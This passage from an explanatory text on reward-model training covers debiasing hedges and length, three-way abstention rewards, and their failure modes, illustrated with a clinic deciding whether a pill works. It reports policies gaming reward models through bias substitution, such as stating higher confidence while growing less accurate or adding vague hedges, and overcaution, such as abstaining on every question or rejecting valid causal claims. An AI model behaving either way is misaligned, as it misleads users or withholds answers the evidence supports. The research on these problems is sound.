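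Fein and colleagues, whose audit found that reward models penalise hedges, also developed a way to remove the penalty without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before its final layer computes a score. The researchers averaged these lists for answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure" and for the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then replaced h with

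h − α(p·h)p

where p·h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose hedged answers lie 2 units along p and plain ones lie at 0, and the final layer deducts 1.5 points per unit. The hedge then costs 3 points without the correction, 1.5 with α at 0.5, and nothing with α at 1.

The correction reduced the bias against hedges in all five reward models. Afterwards, a model still scored the direct version higher where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored the hedged version higher where it ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, stayed at 70.1 per cent.

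The best strength varied between reward models when Fein and colleagues applied the method to stated confidence, such as "confidence: high". They measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured and whether the model had picked the right answer. For one model, full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to about zero. For another, full strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. The method also could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with their right ones.

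Removing a hedging direction would help a vaguely hedged causal claim as much as a good explanation of why the clinic's records are inconclusive, so it would not teach a reward model what the records support. A team could construct a direction for causal wording in the same way, but removing it would mainly shift w. If the causal answer leads by 1.20 points for a trial and by 1.10 when patients chose, removing a wording preference of 1.15 leaves leads of 0.05 and −0.05. The reward model would then rank both pairs correctly and score 100 per cent on an accuracy test, but with β at 1 its preferences would change the policy's odds by only about 5 per cent.

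Other corrections adjust the scores for several traits at once. The full *BIASREDUCER* method estimates which traits most influence the scores on a new set of answers, then edits only the reward model's final layer. It raised accuracy on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models. It also reduced wordiness and flattery in policies trained with one of the edited models.

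Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks length, bold text, exclamation marks or two other surface features. They fix these neurons, less than 2 per cent of the total, at their typical values while the model is scoring. This raised overall accuracy on one benchmark by less than 0.2 points for each of the two reward models tested, while a simple length penalty raised it by 3 points for one of them. Policies trained on preferences labelled with the corrected scores usually improved.

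### When one correction creates another bias

A simple length penalty can make a model more confident but less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and ran each version four times. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

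The researchers call this bias substitution. Training still pushes the policy towards the highest score, so when a developer blocks one easy way of raising it, the policy moves to another that the reward model also rewards. Causal caution is an obvious thing to lose, because explaining what is missing takes words. The scores for the following three answers to the clinic's question are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Minus 1 point per 100 tokens | Minus 2 points per 100 tokens |
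|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded causal claim | 160 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Careful explanation of the gap in the data | 120 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| One-line causal claim | 40 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Without a length penalty, the padded claim scores highest. A mild penalty puts the careful answer first, but a stronger one puts the one-line claim first, and the policy again credits the pill.

Removing a penalty on hedges could go wrong in a similar way. The policy might add "may" and "possibly" to every paragraph and still advise the clinic to buy the pill.

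Testing the reward model alone cannot rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test results can lead to a real improvement, a new bias in place of the old one, or a worse policy, depending only on the model that training starts from. This is because the test uses a fixed set of answers, while the policy explores answers outside that set during training. In their survey of 30 published corrections, no paper reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. The survey includes a method that Fein and Lamparth had developed. In a new test, that method improved the chosen answers with four of five reward models, but results got worse in at least one setting.

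They recommend optimising against the corrected reward with two or more different starting models, at least by selecting the best of many sampled answers. The developer should then measure true quality along with length, confidence and flattery. For causal claims, the developer would also measure hits, false alarms and the share of answers whose only caution is a vague hedge. This process protects only against the biases that someone thought to measure.

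### Rewards with a known answer

Some of these problems disappear if nobody has to judge the answer. A program can set how ill each patient is, who takes the pill and whether the pill has any effect, then generate a clinic's records from those settings. Because the settings include the true cause, the program can reward the policy without a rater or a reward model. This is a proposal for causal claims, though developers already train models this way on mathematics and code.

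A simulated pill may work even when its records don't support that conclusion, so a policy that credits the pill on the strength of confounded records will sometimes be right by luck. Over thousands of simulated clinics, the luck averages out, and the policy's average reward is no higher than the evidence allows. But the proportion of simulated pills that work matters a great deal, because if nearly all of them do, a policy can score well by crediting the pill without using the data at all.

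The reward must also leave room for doubt. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". The problem is the same if everything else earns −1. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that training then treats an honest admission of ignorance and an invented answer alike. A three-way reward separates them: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A policy that is right with probability p can expect to earn

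p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

by answering. This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 3, the expected reward is 4p − 3, so the policy should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

| Probability of being right | Expected reward for answering, λ = 3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.6 | Answer |

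The same calculation limits the share of simulated pills that can work. If 80 per cent work, a policy that always credits the pill earns 0.2 points per question on average. The share has to stay below 75 per cent for this policy to lose points.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the three-way reward on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. Telling 11 leading models about the penalty had little effect. They typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. Training did change behaviour. On the logic puzzles, a small model trained with λ at 1 abstained on about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easier ones, and its errors fell from 15 per cent to below 2 per cent.

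On difficult mathematics problems, a larger penalty led to fewer errors but also far fewer correct answers. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows the average reward if the true penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Average reward if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.54 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.69 |
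| λ = 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.54 |

With errors weighted that way, the very cautious model scores no higher than the one that always answers, and the mildly cautious model scores higher than both. The best penalty in training may be lower than the one the formula gives, so a team should test several penalties before choosing one.

### Too much caution

With λ at 20, the puzzle model abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes the same failure in training on factual questions, where fixed three-way rewards often led models to abstain on every query. When all of a model's sampled answers to a question are abstentions, they get the same reward, so the model can't learn anything from them.

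Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a reward that is sound in theory can have this result. If a policy is right 60 per cent of the time and λ is 3, answering every question earns an average of −0.6, so training makes the policy abstain more. If a single mechanism controls whether it answers, it also abstains on questions that it would get right 95 per cent of the time.

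The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model should pull the policy back, but this pull weakens as the policy answers less often. If s is the probability of answering, the effects of both the reward and the penalty are multiplied by s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers one question in a hundred, so the policy gets stuck. Its average reward still climbs from −0.6 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart. In experiments with language models, the reward made the models stop answering, within ten training steps, questions that they could still solve.

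A common training method can also change the threshold, because it rescales the rewards within each group of sampled responses. When answers have become rare, this rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. Che and colleagues show that the policy then learns as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose. A policy meant to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident would learn to answer when it is more than 50 per cent confident, unless it had already stopped answering.

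One solution is to make the policy answer every question during training and state its confidence, c. One part of the reward is for being correct, and the other is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This second part is highest on average when c equals the true probability of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. The developer applies a confidence threshold only after training, withholding answers below 75 per cent, and can change it without retraining the model. In experiments, this approach increased accuracy and the number of questions answered, and it made the stated confidence more reliable.

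The reward for causal questions needs a further change, because "the records cannot settle this" is sometimes the correct answer rather than an abstention. A team that knows how each data set was produced can score that answer +1 when the data are weak and −λ when they come from a sound trial. If half of the training questions describe sound trials and λ is 3, a policy that always gives this answer averages 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 per question. If the answer were scored as an abstention, the policy would average 0 and could keep giving it. To get the +1, the policy should also have to name the specific problem with the data, since otherwise a stock phrase could be enough.

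Refusing a conclusion that a good trial supports does harm. In the trial where 70 of 100 treated and 40 of 100 untreated patients recovered, a clinic that withholds the pill because it is told "correlation is not causation" would lose about 30 recoveries for every 100 similar patients. One model in Chang's tests rejected most valid causal claims, and asking a finished model to reconsider its causal claims could make it more likely to do the same.

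Suppose that a remedy reduces a model's false alarms on weak data from 40 to 10 per cent, but also reduces the share of sound trials it accepts as evidence of a cause from 90 to 50 per cent. A test made up only of weak data would show a 75 per cent drop in errors. On a test with equal numbers of weak data sets and sound trials, the overall error rate would rise from 25 to 30 per cent. The model names causes less often, but it also distinguishes sound trials from weak data slightly less well, with d′ falling from 1.53 to 1.28.
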